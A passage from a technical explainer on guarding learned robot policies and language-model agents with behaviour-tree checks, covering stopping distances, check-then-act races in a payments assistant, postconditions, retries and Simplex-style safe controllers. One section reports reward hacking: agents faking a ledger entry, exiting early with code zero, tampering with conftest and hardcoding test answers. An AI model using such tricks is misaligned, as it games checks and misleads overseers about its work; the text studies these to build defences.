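Here the outer Sequence is reactive and the inner one has memory. If a person comes close, the outer Sequence halts the inner one and resets its progress, so the tree tests "cup in gripper" again before the arm resumes. Nav2's *PersistentSequence* instead keeps its progress after a halt, so with that node the robot would go on placing a cup that the person might have taken away.

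With this solution, the tree no longer detects if the cup slips out halfway down, and the arm completes the movement with an empty gripper. A looser condition, such as "cup in gripper, or within two centimetres of the tabletop", avoids this. It should stay true during any normal placement, and it still fails if the cup drops to the floor.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

Re-testing at every tick still leaves a delay, which translates into a distance. Take a mobile robot that drives at speed v = 1 m/s. The tree ticks every T = 0.1 seconds, the halt takes d = 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, and the brakes slow the robot by b = 2 m/s². In the worst case the condition becomes false just after a check, so a whole tick period passes before the tree notices. From that moment, the robot travels

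v(T + d) + v²/(2b) = 1 × 0.2 + 1/4 = 0.45 m.

Braking takes v/b = 0.5 seconds, so the robot stops 0.7 seconds after the condition became false. A person walking towards the robot at a brisk 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 m in that time. The condition therefore has to fail while the two are at least 1.57 m apart, or the robot may still be moving when they meet.

If the tick rate falls to 2 Hz, the distance grows by more than a metre. The rate can fall this low when the learned policy computes its next command inside the tick and takes half a second to do it.

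| Tick rate | Robot travels | Time to standstill | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.45 m | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 2 Hz | 0.85 m | 1.1 s | 1.76 m | 2.61 m |

At these speeds, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 m, whether the delay comes from the tree, a sensor or the network. T has to be the longest gap between two ticks, not the average. For a tree that normally ticks ten times a second but freezes for one second every hour, T is 1 second.

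The half-metre threshold in the cup example looks too small. The arm must never move while a person is within half a metre of it, but it takes a moment to stop. If the condition fails only at half a metre, the arm violates this safety property each time somebody walks up to it. The condition therefore has to fail at half a metre plus the stopping distance. For an arm moving at 0.25 m/s, with the same ticks and brakes, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 0.59 m, nearly all of it from the person's walking, so the condition should test for people within about 1.1 m.

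Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues leave a margin of this kind for their robot's battery. The charge must never fall below 20%, so the tree sends the robot to the charging station at 30%, on the assumption that 10% of the charge is enough to get there from anywhere.

### Assuming that the world stands still

Formal work on behaviour trees usually assumes that these delays don't occur. In *BehaVerify*, a tool that checks trees before they run, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) assume that every node returns at once and that the environment changes only between ticks. A node waiting for a long calculation returns Running immediately so that it doesn't block the tree. Under these assumptions, a condition that succeeded at the left of the tree is still true when the action at the right receives its tick.

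A slow condition can make the results of earlier checks out of date before the action is ticked. Suppose the tree first tests for people with a laser scanner and then uses a vision model to check whether the cup is in the gripper, which takes 0.4 seconds. When the arm is ticked, the laser result is 0.4 seconds old, and a person may have come 0.64 m closer. Swapping the two conditions helps because the tree then makes the more urgent check, the one for people, just before it ticks the arm.

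It is better to run the slow model beside the tree and have it write its answers to the blackboard. The tree can then keep ticking at 10 Hz, but it may be reading an old answer. BehaviorTree.CPP can attach a timestamp to each blackboard entry, which lets a designer write a condition that fails when the entry is more than, say, 0.2 seconds old. If the model stalls, the robot then stops. This is inconvenient but safe, except for robots that can't safely stop, such as drones, which need a safe controller to take over.

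Many recent learned robot policies compute a block of motor commands at once, perhaps a second's worth, because this gives smoother movement and requires fewer runs of the network. If the action node passes the whole block to the motor controller, a halt may prevent only the next block, and the robot will still carry out the rest of the current one. For the mobile robot above, one more second at full speed adds 2.6 m to the distance it needs to stop.

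The remedy is to keep the policy's block of commands inside the wrapper. On each tick, the wrapper tests the conditions and releases one command if they hold. If a condition fails, it discards the rest of the block. The motor controller also needs a way to discard commands it has already queued. With both in place, the stopping distance is the same as for a policy that computes one command at a time.

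### When the call cannot be interrupted

None of this helps much with the payments assistant. Even if the bank took ten seconds to answer a call to pay, the tree could do little about a transfer the bank had already accepted. According to the documentation of EyeAuras, a desktop automation product that uses behaviour trees, cancelling an action can't force it to stop if it doesn't respond to the request, and can't undo what it has already done. So the last useful check is the one before the call, and its result may no longer be true when the money moves.

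Suppose the account holds 5,000 and a condition in the tree requires the balance to cover the payment. Two copies of the assistant are processing invoices, and each proposes a payment of 3,000.

| Step | Payment A | Payment B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 5,000 covers 3,000 | – | 5,000 |
| 2 | – | Check: 5,000 covers 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | Pay | – | 2,000 |
| 4 | – | Pay | −1,000 |

Both checks were correct when the gate made them, but the account is overdrawn anyway. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The postcondition at the left of the tree has the same weakness. If both copies pick up the same invoice and find that the ledger doesn't show it as paid, both will pay it.

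The gap between reading a value and acting on it is often longer for a language-model agent than for most software, because the agent may spend several seconds reasoning or wait hours for a person's approval. Tests of tool-using agents published in 2025 and 2026 found such gaps in ordinary multi-step tasks, typically when an agent read something in one call and relied on it several calls later. Warnings in the prompt helped little, but merging the check and the action into a single tool removed most of the gap. The approval pauses that Khan tested have a related fault, which lies in the frameworks rather than the agents.

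Only some conditions need protection. "Amount equal to the invoice" stays true if nobody can edit the stored invoice or the proposed amount after the check. "Recipient on the approved list" becomes false only if somebody removes the recipient. The balance changes with every payment, so the balance condition is the one that needs protection, and programmers have three standard ways to provide it.

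A lock reserves the account for one payment at a time. The gate takes the lock, reads the balance, pays, and then releases the lock. Payment B has to wait, and its check then fails because the account holds only 2,000. This works only if every program that can move the money uses the same lock. A lock also works poorly with slow approvals, because a manager who takes all afternoon to approve one payment would hold up all the others.

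A database transaction can check the balance and change it in a single step, so that it falls by 3,000 if it is at least 3,000 and otherwise stays the same. The designer has to choose the right settings, because many databases by default allow two transactions to read the same balance before either writes, which would recreate the problem in the table. The strictest setting guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after the other.

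Re-checking at commit means testing the condition again when the change takes effect. The gate can note the version number of the account record at the first check, and the database accepts the payment only if that number is still the same. Nobody has to wait during a long approval, but a payment may fail at the end and need a new check. The second check has to be part of the same step as the change, because a separate check just before the payment still leaves a short gap in which the record can change.

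All of these remedies are straightforward when the balance and the payment are in one database. But the assistant's money is at a bank, and the company can't lock the bank's records. The company can reserve each amount in its own ledger, in a transaction, before it sends the order. This stops two of its own payments from using the same money, but a direct debit that reaches the bank in the meantime can still use it, and only the bank can refuse a payment based on the true balance.

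## Postconditions: checking after an action ends

After an action ends, the wrapper can check the result instead of predicting it. The canonical pattern contains a postcondition, but it tests it before the action and can return Success without testing it again afterwards.

### How the pattern reports a false success

In the earlier run of the cup tree, the learned policy never had to signal that it had finished. Many policies do signal this, for example through an extra output trained to mark the end of the task. Suppose this output fires on tick 20, while the gripper is still holding the cup ten centimetres above the table. Suppose also that the cup tree is the first child of a larger Sequence, whose second child drives the robot back to the kitchen. Tick 20 then goes as follows.

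1. The Fallback ticks "cup on table", which correctly returns Failure.
2. It ticks the inner Sequence, and all three preconditions return Success.
3. "Place cup" wrongly returns Success.
4. The inner Sequence therefore returns Success, and so does the Fallback.
5. The larger Sequence ticks "drive to kitchen", and the wheels start to turn.

The tree had the right answer at step 1, but the policy's report overrode it.

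How long the error lasts depends on the larger Sequence. If it is reactive, "cup on table" fails again on tick 21 and the tick goes back to "place cup". If the policy then returns Running, the larger Sequence halts the drive after a tenth of a second. If the policy repeats its false Success on every tick, the larger Sequence ticks the drive each time too, and the robot leaves with the cup. The cup tree stops returning Success only when the robot has moved far enough for "robot at table" to fail.

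A Sequence with memory doesn't tick the cup tree again until the whole Sequence has finished, so if the rest of the robot's round takes ten minutes, the error lasts ten minutes. If the cup tree is the entire tree, the error may be permanent, because many programs stop ticking once the root returns Success.

Even a one-tick delay can be too long. If the next child messages the guest that the cup has arrived, the message goes out before tick 21.

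Colledanchise and Ögren recommend pairing each action with an explicit success condition, partly because an action's own status can be ambiguous. If the door is already unlocked, "unlock door" might succeed immediately, or it might try to turn the key further and fail. Placing the condition to the left of the action removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't catch an action that wrongly reports having unlocked the door.

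### Two repairs

One repair is to test the postcondition again at the end:

Sequence(Precondition, Action, Postcondition)

On its own, this Sequence would pay an invoice that the company has already paid, so it should stay inside the Fallback:

Fallback(ledger shows the invoice as paid, Sequence(recipient on the approved list, amount equal to the invoice, pay, ledger shows the invoice as paid))

This suits `pay`, which starts and finishes within one tick. The first test reads the ledger before the payment and the last test reads it afterwards. If the ledger takes a minute to update, the designer also needs a node that waits before the last test, or the tree will report a successful payment as a failure.

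The repair is less useful for a slow action such as placing a cup. In the notation used earlier, the repaired pattern returns Success in the states

Succ(C) ∪ (Fail(C) ∩ Succ(P) ∩ Succ(A) ∩ Succ(C))

If neither the world nor the sensor readings change during a tick, the part in brackets is empty, because C can't both fail and succeed. The last test therefore fails whenever the policy returns Success, even if the cup has just landed and the camera would recognise it 0.3 seconds later.

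For a slow action, then, the policy's report of Success is no use as evidence. Either the postcondition will confirm it on a later tick, or it is wrong. The other repair ignores the report and derives the status from the postcondition alone. It uses decorators, which are nodes with a single child whose status they can change. One decorator turns the policy's Success into Running, so the pattern succeeds only when "cup on table" does. A second decorator, which Colledanchise and Ögren describe, returns Failure if its child is still Running after a set time:

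Fallback(cup on table, Sequence(the three preconditions, at most ten seconds(Success becomes Running(place cup))))

Without the time limit, a policy that had stopped moving too early would leave the robot waiting forever.

This would be a dangerous way to repair the payments tree. An action that has returned Success starts again on its next tick, so the arm would try again and `pay` would make another payment. If a designer does use it there, the node has to record that it has sent the order and then only wait.

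Both repairs make the pattern as reliable as its postcondition. This is an improvement only if the postcondition is more reliable than the policy's own report, and a postcondition computed by a learned judge may not be.

### "Post-conditions" in BehaviorTree.CPP

Post-conditions in BehaviorTree.CPP are short scripts attached to a node, and they don't enforce a check on the action's result. ROS's *tree_node.h* lists four attributes that hold these scripts: `_onHalted`, `_onFailure`, `_onSuccess` and `_post`. When a node returns Success, the library runs `_onSuccess` and then `_post`. When it returns Failure, the library runs `_onFailure` and then `_post`. In the source code that ROS publishes, the library discards whatever value the script computes. If a designer writes the test "cup on table" into `_post`, a node that returns Success will still do so when the test is false.

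The scripts are useful for bookkeeping, such as setting a blackboard entry when an action finishes. However, the library runs the `_onSuccess` script even when `_successIf` has made the node succeed without running its action, so a script that counts payments would then count a payment the assistant never made.

A programmer can change a node's status with a separate function that the library calls after each tick. This function can turn Success into Failure, so it can implement a real check. It can't turn Success into Running, because the library ignores any replacement other than Success or Failure. It also runs after the scripts, so by the time it rejects a false success, `_onSuccess` may already have written "delivered" to the blackboard. An ordinary condition node in the tree is simpler, and a reviewer can see it.

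### When a late check still protects

A postcondition detects a bad result only after it has happened. If a cup has fallen and broken, "cup on table" correctly returns Failure on every later tick, but the cup stays broken. A postcondition can therefore monitor a safety property such as "no money ever goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list", but can't enforce it. For irreversible events such as a fall down a staircase, Colledanchise and Ögren put the protective condition to the left of the main task, where it can take effect before the event happens.

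A check that runs after an action can still prevent harm if the wrapper can undo the action. A coding agent can work on a copy of the program, and the wrapper can throw the copy away if the tests fail. A database can check the postcondition inside the transaction and roll back all the changes if it fails. This works as long as nothing outside the system has reacted to the action in the meantime. For example, if an email has already told a supplier about a ledger entry, cancelling the entry doesn't recall the email.

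Staging is often better. The payments assistant could write its orders to a draft batch, which a program checks for unknown recipients, duplicate invoices and an unusual total before sending anything to the bank. The postcondition of drafting is then the precondition of sending, and the check has become a gate. The arm can do something similar by lowering the cup but keeping its fingers closed until a force sensor shows that the table is carrying the weight. (How far a wrapper can get by holding actions back until a later event is a question for the theory of runtime enforcement.)

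Neither measure helps with a transfer that the bank has executed. The company can ask for the money back, but whether it gets any depends on the bank and the recipient.

### Effects that the postcondition leaves out

If the arm knocks over a vase while putting the cup on the table, the postcondition "cup on table" still succeeds, and so does the whole tree.

The formal definitions in *CABTO* help to show what is missing. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, a list of facts it should make true (add) and a list of facts it should make false (del). From a state s, the intended result is

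s ∪ add \ del

that is, the old facts plus the new ones, minus those the action should end. *CABTO* requires the control policy's actual effects to match this result exactly, with nothing added and nothing left out.

The automatic check in *CABTO* is weaker than this requirement. It runs the policy in simulation from a state where the preconditions hold, and accepts it if the final state contains at least

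pre ∪ add \ del

For the cup, that might be "robot at table", "cup on table" and "gripper empty". A final state that also contains "vase on floor" passes. A state that still lists the cup at its old location also passes, because the check doesn't test whether the facts in del have become false. The policy is accepted after one successful run, which shows that it can produce the intended effect but not that it usually does.

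Actions often fail to produce their intended effects. In *CABTO*, a vision-language model chose policies for five common actions, including picking up an object and opening a container. It succeeded in 31 of 50 trials when it learned from failed runs, compared with 22 without that feedback. With feedback from execution, the model also corrected 74% of faulty action descriptions, but only 40% of those that failed to mention that a moved object is no longer at its old location.

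A stricter postcondition would compare the states before and after the action and allow only the intended changes. This is practical for software. After the payment to Hartley Paper, the wrapper can require exactly one new ledger entry, for 1,840 to that supplier, and no change to any supplier record. It should compare only changes made from the assistant's account, because a colleague's work in the same database would otherwise cause false alarms. For a robot, the comparison covers only conditions that its designers have defined and its sensors can measure. If no condition covers the vase, the check will not detect the accident.

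### Trying again

When a postcondition fails, the tree can run the action again. *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a two-armed robot that makes smoothies from replica fruit. A learned policy carries out each action. π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, puts fruit into the blender. Diffusion Policy, a smaller model trained separately on demonstrations of each step, handles the lid and the switch. The policy runs for up to 20 seconds, and then a vision-language model uses images from before and after the action to judge whether a condition such as "strawberry in blender" holds. If the model judges that it doesn't, the tree runs the action again. After three failed attempts in total, it calls a member of staff.

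If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of three succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

The single-attempt figures below come from ten trials per action, and the last column applies the formula.

| Action | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 30% | 66% |
| Insert banana or kiwi | 60% | 94% |
| Close the lid | 70% | 97% |
| Switch on or off | 100% | 100% |

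The robot completed the task from start to finish, with some retries, but Suzuki and colleagues estimate its chance of doing so at about 34%. Most of the risk of failure comes from the recipe's two strawberries. With six strawberries, the estimate falls to 6%. Doubling the number of attempts would raise the success rate for a single strawberry to 88%, which is still a problem in a long recipe.

These estimates are rough, because three successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Attempts are also unlikely to be independent if a failed grasp pushes the strawberry out of reach.

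The estimates also leave out mistakes by the judge, which Suzuki and colleagues did not measure separately. If the judge passed one in ten failed strawberry attempts and never rejected a good one, the tree would report a false success 7% of the time with one attempt (0.7 × 0.1) and 14% of the time with three, because the judge could make a mistake after each failure. About 19% of reported successes would be false. Retries therefore increase both real and false successes.

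Suzuki and colleagues recommend that the judge return Failure when uncertain. They argue that a false Failure uses up at most the remaining attempts, while a false Success lets the tree continue without the result it needs, with no limit on the damage. This advice is sensible for a blender lid. It is less convincing for fruit, since a retry after a false Failure can put an extra strawberry in the blender, and it would be bad for payments. If the bank executes a transfer but its reply gets lost, a retry pays the supplier twice. The usual protection is to send the same unique identifier with every attempt at a transfer, so that the bank can recognise and ignore repeats. Where the bank doesn't offer this, a person should check the account before anyone tries again.

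### Inserting what was missing

Repeating an action does not help if something it needs is missing. In one simulated task used in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app, and its first call fails because it has not logged in. An ordinary agent kept making unauthorised calls and malformed login attempts until it ran out of steps, and it passed one of the task's ten tests.

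The Verify-Backtrack Loop keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The language model assesses the current goal when it first reaches the top, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. If the model judges the goal complete, the program removes it. If the goal is useful but blocked, the program puts the missing prerequisite on top of it, which in this case was "log in". If the goal doesn't serve the task, the program returns to the goal below. After two failures in a row, the model also names a cause, and the program then inserts a prerequisite, tries again or goes back. With this loop, the same agent logged in, made the payment and passed all ten tests.

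The method resembles backward chaining, except that the model works out the prerequisites during the run instead of a designer listing them beforehand. Liu and colleagues compared it with ReAct, a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The table shows success on the 417 harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps.

| Model | ReAct | Full loop | Without the readiness check | Without the diagnosis |
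|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |

The smallest model gained the most. GPT-4o's improvement amounts to six tasks, although it gained more on simulated household tasks, where success rose from 85.1% to 94.8%. With the two larger models, removing either part of the loop brought AppWorld success below that of plain ReAct, so the goal stack can do harm when only half of the control around it is in place. The loop roughly doubled the tokens Qwen3.5-9B used per task, but the model solved so many more tasks that the tokens used per solved task fell by over 40%.

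The loop has serious gaps as a safety measure. The model that acts also judges whether a goal is complete. If it wrongly judges a goal complete, the loop removes that goal from the stack, much as a false Success moves a behaviour tree on to its next child. Going back changes the plan but does not undo actions already taken, such as a payment. The program requires inserted prerequisites to be concrete, achievable and new, and it limits the depth of the stack, but none of these rules concerns permission. If the missing prerequisite is "recipient on the approved list", the loop could lead the assistant to add the recipient, just as backward chaining could. The loop therefore needs gates of the kind described earlier around every action, including actions that serve an inserted goal.

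### Passing the check without doing the task

A postcondition can miss an agent's honest mistakes, and an agent can also satisfy it without achieving its purpose. For example, a payments assistant that can write to the ledger can make "ledger shows the invoice as paid" true by adding an entry without transferring any money. Researchers call this reward hacking when training rewards the agent for satisfying the check.

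Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because their usual postcondition is a set of automatic tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of a wrong solution passing the tests. Ordinary cases come from gaps in the tests, while in reward hacking the agent uses something it should not have, such as an official solution it found on the internet.

Some shortcuts don't require a solution. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies two of them in fairly small models. In one, a submission exits before the tests have run and returns an exit code of zero, the number programs use to report success, so it can look like a pass. The other uses conftest, a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that can change how it reports results. A manual inspection of 400 submissions that the study's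 detector had flagged confirmed that every one was a hack. This is good evidence that the flags are right, but it doesn't measure how common the hacks are or how many the detector missed.

Other shortcuts produce code that partly works. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents long programming projects with visible tests for individual features, and also runs a second set of tests on the result. The agents had similar pass rates on the visible tests, but their programs differed in how well they did what the developer wanted. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but didn't share data. Others stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a table and looked them up.

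Two more kinds of measurement from 2025 support the same conclusion. Researchers gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions, and leading models passed many of them. Other researchers took solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran them against the projects' full test suites, where some failed. The success rates quoted earlier for that benchmark therefore measure how often agents pass its tests, and somewhat overstate how many issues they fixed.

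Hidden tests are the most common defence against agents that game the tests. An agent can't store the answers to tests it has never seen, so hidden tests work well against lookup tables. They work less well if the agent can submit repeatedly and learn from each result. Hidden tests can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* describes a useful minimum standard, in which the tests must fail on the original faulty program and pass on the official repair. This rules out tests that always pass or always fail. But it covers only two versions of the program, so the tests may still misjudge the agent's version. In everyday work there is usually no official repair, so somebody has to write the hidden tests from the specification.

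To prevent tampering, a postcondition, like a gate, should use evidence from a source the agent can't change. For the payments assistant, that source is the bank's record of the transfer, not a ledger the assistant can edit. For a coding agent, the check should run the tests in a separate environment with its own configuration files, and count a pass only when the testing tool reports a result for every test. This stops the exit-code trick and the conftest trick. It doesn't stop a lookup table, which gives the right answers to tests that run properly. A bank record also doesn't show whether the invoice was genuine.

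Several postconditions together are harder to satisfy by accident than one. The cup tree could require that the cup is on the table and upright, the gripper is empty and the vase is still standing. If two checks each miss one bad result in ten, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. Two cameras mounted side by side don't have independent errors, since a reflection that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other. A camera and a force sensor are a better pair. But even a long list covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and an agent searching for a way to pass the checks will tend to find failures missing from the list.

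A postcondition check is weaker evidence of success if the agent was trained on it. Suppose engineers train the placing policy with the camera's "cup on table" signal as its reward. Training then favours any behaviour that produces the signal, including putting the cup so close to the edge that it soon falls off, and that behaviour will pass the same camera check at run time. A force sensor gives better evidence, as long as it was not used in training.

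## Handing over to a safe controller

When a check fails in the wrappers described so far, a gate discards a call to `pay` or the tree halts the arm. This is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A drone that stops its motors in flight will fall, so it needs a safe controller to take over from the learned agent.

### A tree with two backup controllers

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, place two backup controllers to the left of a neural network. With the names written out, their tree reads:

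Sequence(Fallback(safety condition, emergency controller), Fallback(time condition, model-based controller), learned controller)

On every tick, the tree first tests the safety condition. If the condition fails, the tree ticks only the emergency controller. If it holds, the tree checks whether the time limit has passed. It then ticks the model-based controller if the limit has passed, or the learned controller if time remains.

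The emergency controller protects a safety property, such as "the drone never flies below 1,000 feet". The model-based controller protects a liveness property, such as "the drone eventually completes its mission", because a learned controller could stay clear of the ground forever without doing so. Engineers derive the model-based controller from the machine's equations of motion and prove that it reaches the goal, though perhaps slowly. The clock that limits the learned controller's time has to run from the start of the task. If it restarted after each emergency, the learned controller would get its full time allowance again, and the task might never end.

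### Why the learned controller can be arbitrary

The proof represents the machine's full state (height, speed, tilt and so on) as a point x in a state space. A controller is a rule f that maps the state at one tick to the state at the next. The designer specifies a set O of forbidden states. The proof then uses three definitions.

- A controller is safe, for a set of starting states I, if it never enters O from any start in I.
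- It is finite-time successful, for a region R′, if from every start in R′ it reaches its success region S within a fixed time and stays in R′ until then.
- It is safeguarding, with margin d, if it is safe from I, finite-time successful from a region that contains I, and I contains every reachable state outside S that lies within distance d of S.

Lemma 2 concerns a Sequence of two children. Suppose the first child is safeguarding with margin d, and the second is any controller at all with

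max ‖x − f₂(x)‖ < d

where the maximum is over all states x. Then the Sequence is safe.

Sprague and Ögren take the lemma from Colledanchise and Ögren, whose proof is short. The second child has control only while the state is in S. It moves the state by less than d in each tick, so if the state leaves S, the first state outside S is in I. The next tick goes to the first child, which never enters O from a start in I and eventually brings the state back to S, where the argument repeats. The proof assumes nothing about the second child except the limit on its step length, so the lemma holds for an untrained network or one trained to crash the drone.

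Suppose the drone must stay above 1,000 feet and can descend at no more than 50 feet per second, the tree ticks every 0.1 seconds, and the emergency controller can slow a descent by 25 feet per second each second. Stopping a full-speed descent takes 50²/(2 × 25) = 50 feet, and the drone can lose another 5 feet between ticks, so the emergency controller has to take over at 1,055 feet or higher. If the learned controller can tilt the drone into a dive at 100 feet per second, the two distances become 200 and 10 feet, and the threshold rises to 1,210 feet. The threshold has to be based on what the drone can physically do, including the effects of its surroundings, such as a downdraught, because a learned controller may do something it never did in testing.

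Theorem 1 applies the lemma to the full tree and adds a guarantee that it reaches the goal. Both the model-based and the learned controller have to respect the step length d, and they have to agree on what counts as the goal. The theorem also requires

S₁ = R′ₘ ∪ Sₘ

Here S₁ contains the states in which the emergency controller is inactive, R′ₘ those from which the model-based controller reaches the goal, and Sₘ the goal itself. If S₁ were larger, the emergency controller might hand over in a place where the model-based controller gets stuck. If it were smaller, the emergency controller might interrupt the model-based controller on its way. When the two sides match, the learned controller can waste at most its time allowance, and after that the other two controllers finish the job. (Trees of other shapes need their own convergence arguments.)

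### When to hand control back

In practice the two sides rarely match exactly. Control can also chatter, switching rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Colledanchise and Ögren show that, for short enough ticks, a boundary is free of chattering wherever at least one controller moves the state away from it. An emergency controller has to move the state back towards the boundary, so only the learned controller can meet this condition. If the learned controller keeps commanding a descent, the drone will hover around 1,055 feet, changing controllers several times a second. It will never violate the safety property, but the mission will make no progress.

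The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The drone's emergency controller could take over at 1,055 feet and climb to 1,300 before it hands back control. Theorem 2 therefore replaces the single region S₁ with a small region S′ and a larger one S″, such that

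S′ ⊂ R′ₘ ∪ Sₘ ⊂ S″

When the state leaves S″, the emergency controller takes over and keeps control until the state is in S′. From there, the model-based controller can reach the goal without interruption. If the model-based controller can't reach the goal from a state in S″, it must leave S″ within a finite time so that the emergency controller can take over and return the state to S′.

### The pendulum test

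Sprague and Ögren tested the tree in simulation on a standard control engineering exercise. A pole hangs from a cart on a straight track, and the controller has to swing the pole upright by pushing the cart left and right, then bring the cart to rest at the centre. The network learned from 354,918 examples of optimal control. It was imprecise near the goal, so the model-based controller makes the last small corrections even in the learned branch. The emergency controller pushes the cart back if it moves too far from the centre.

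| Controller | Time to reach the goal | Impulse (total force applied over time) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.249 s | 3.696 |
| Neural network | 10.253 s | 3.734 |
| Model-based | 20.161 s | 8.402 |
| Combined tree | 14.785 s | 4.479 |

The network alone is nearly optimal but has no guarantee. The combined tree takes 44% longer than the network but 27% less time than the model-based controller, and it needs only about half that controller's impulse. In one simulation, the tree reaches its 10-second time limit and switches to the model-based controller a quarter of a second before the network would have finished. If the run in the table used the same limit, a slightly longer limit might have removed most of the gap between the tree and the network.

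The table describes the swing-up of one simulated pendulum, so it illustrates what is given up for the guarantee more than it tests the guarantee. The guarantee depends on the proof, which has two problems.

Sprague and Ögren make a slip in notation when they check that the pendulum meets the conditions of Theorem 2. They define S′ as all positions up to the emergency threshold and S″ as the states near the centre at almost zero speed. This makes S′ the larger region, but Theorem 2 requires it to be the smaller one. Swapping the two definitions repairs the proof, and the algorithms already use the two regions in the right order.

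The other, more serious problem is that the simulation of an emergency uses a much lower emergency threshold than the proof. The proof sets the threshold at π²(π + ū), where ū is the maximum force on the cart, because the model-based controller never takes the cart further from the centre than that. This exceeds 31 units for any value of ū, but the simulation uses 4. The safety argument still holds at 4 if the track is long enough for the cart to brake. But the model-based controller may need to take the cart beyond 4 units, and the emergency controller would then interrupt it, possibly repeatedly. This may never happen in practice, but the theorem does not rule it out, so the simulated tree is not proven to reach the goal.

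Using the proven threshold would require a track that extends more than 93 units to each side because, by the paper's calculation, a cart that reaches the threshold at top speed needs a further distance of twice the threshold to stop. The network, by contrast, swings the pole up by moving the cart about one unit.

### Simplex and aviation

Control engineers used a very similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, long before behaviour trees reached robotics. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them while the system was running. It has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. Crenshaw (2008) credits the computer scientist Lui Sha with the general idea of combining two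 algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority rather than to verify it.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller keeps control forever once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lets the neural controller resume control. Mehmood et al. (2021) drop the requirement that the safe controller be verified in advance. Their monitor stores a sequence of backup commands that it has already checked, and uses it if the new proposals fail the check.

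Simplex shares the pendulum's problem with large margins. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the learned controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the safe controller. A cautious estimate forces the monitor to intervene when there is no danger. They use several safe controllers for a mobile robot and work out the certified region during operation, which gives the learned controller more room. (Calculating such regions is also the main task in building a shield.)

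Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* offers it as an alternative to proving a complex function correct at design time. Engineers must then justify trust in the wrapper instead, and NASA's guidance requires them to do so before anyone uses it. This helps only if the wrapper is simpler than the function it guards. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises doubts about whether it would be simpler for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a learned vision component. A monitor that checks whether the component has found the centre line may also need to interpret camera images.

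The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter jet avoids this difficulty because it needs only the aircraft's position and motion and a terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software continually predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. An engineer interviewed in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* says it then returns control to the pilot immediately, and presents this as the model for guarding autonomous aircraft too.

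In development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Even if those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same totals from the head of the company's Israeli branch in December 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Counting saves involves some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving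 the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

This is good evidence that a takeover can work outside the laboratory, but Auto GCAS protects human pilots, who can override it. An override makes sense for a trained pilot who can see that the terrain map is wrong, but a learned agent should not have one, because the guarantee would then depend on the agent's judgement again.

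### What the tree adds

The three designs have the same parts.

| Design | Untrusted part | Test for taking over | Safe controller | When control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Simplex | High-performance controller | System about to leave the safe region | Simple verified controller | Never |
| Sprague and Ögren's tree | Learned controller | Cart too far from the centre | Push back, then brake | Cart almost at rest near the centre |
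| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Collision with the ground imminent | Roll level and pull up | Collision no longer imminent |

The first child of the tree is essentially Simplex in a different notation, and the notation itself doesn't make the drone safer. Colledanchise and Ögren trace it to an older idea, Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, in which a higher-priority controller can suppress those below it. They add that finite state machines, an older notation in which a program moves between named states, could express all their example trees.

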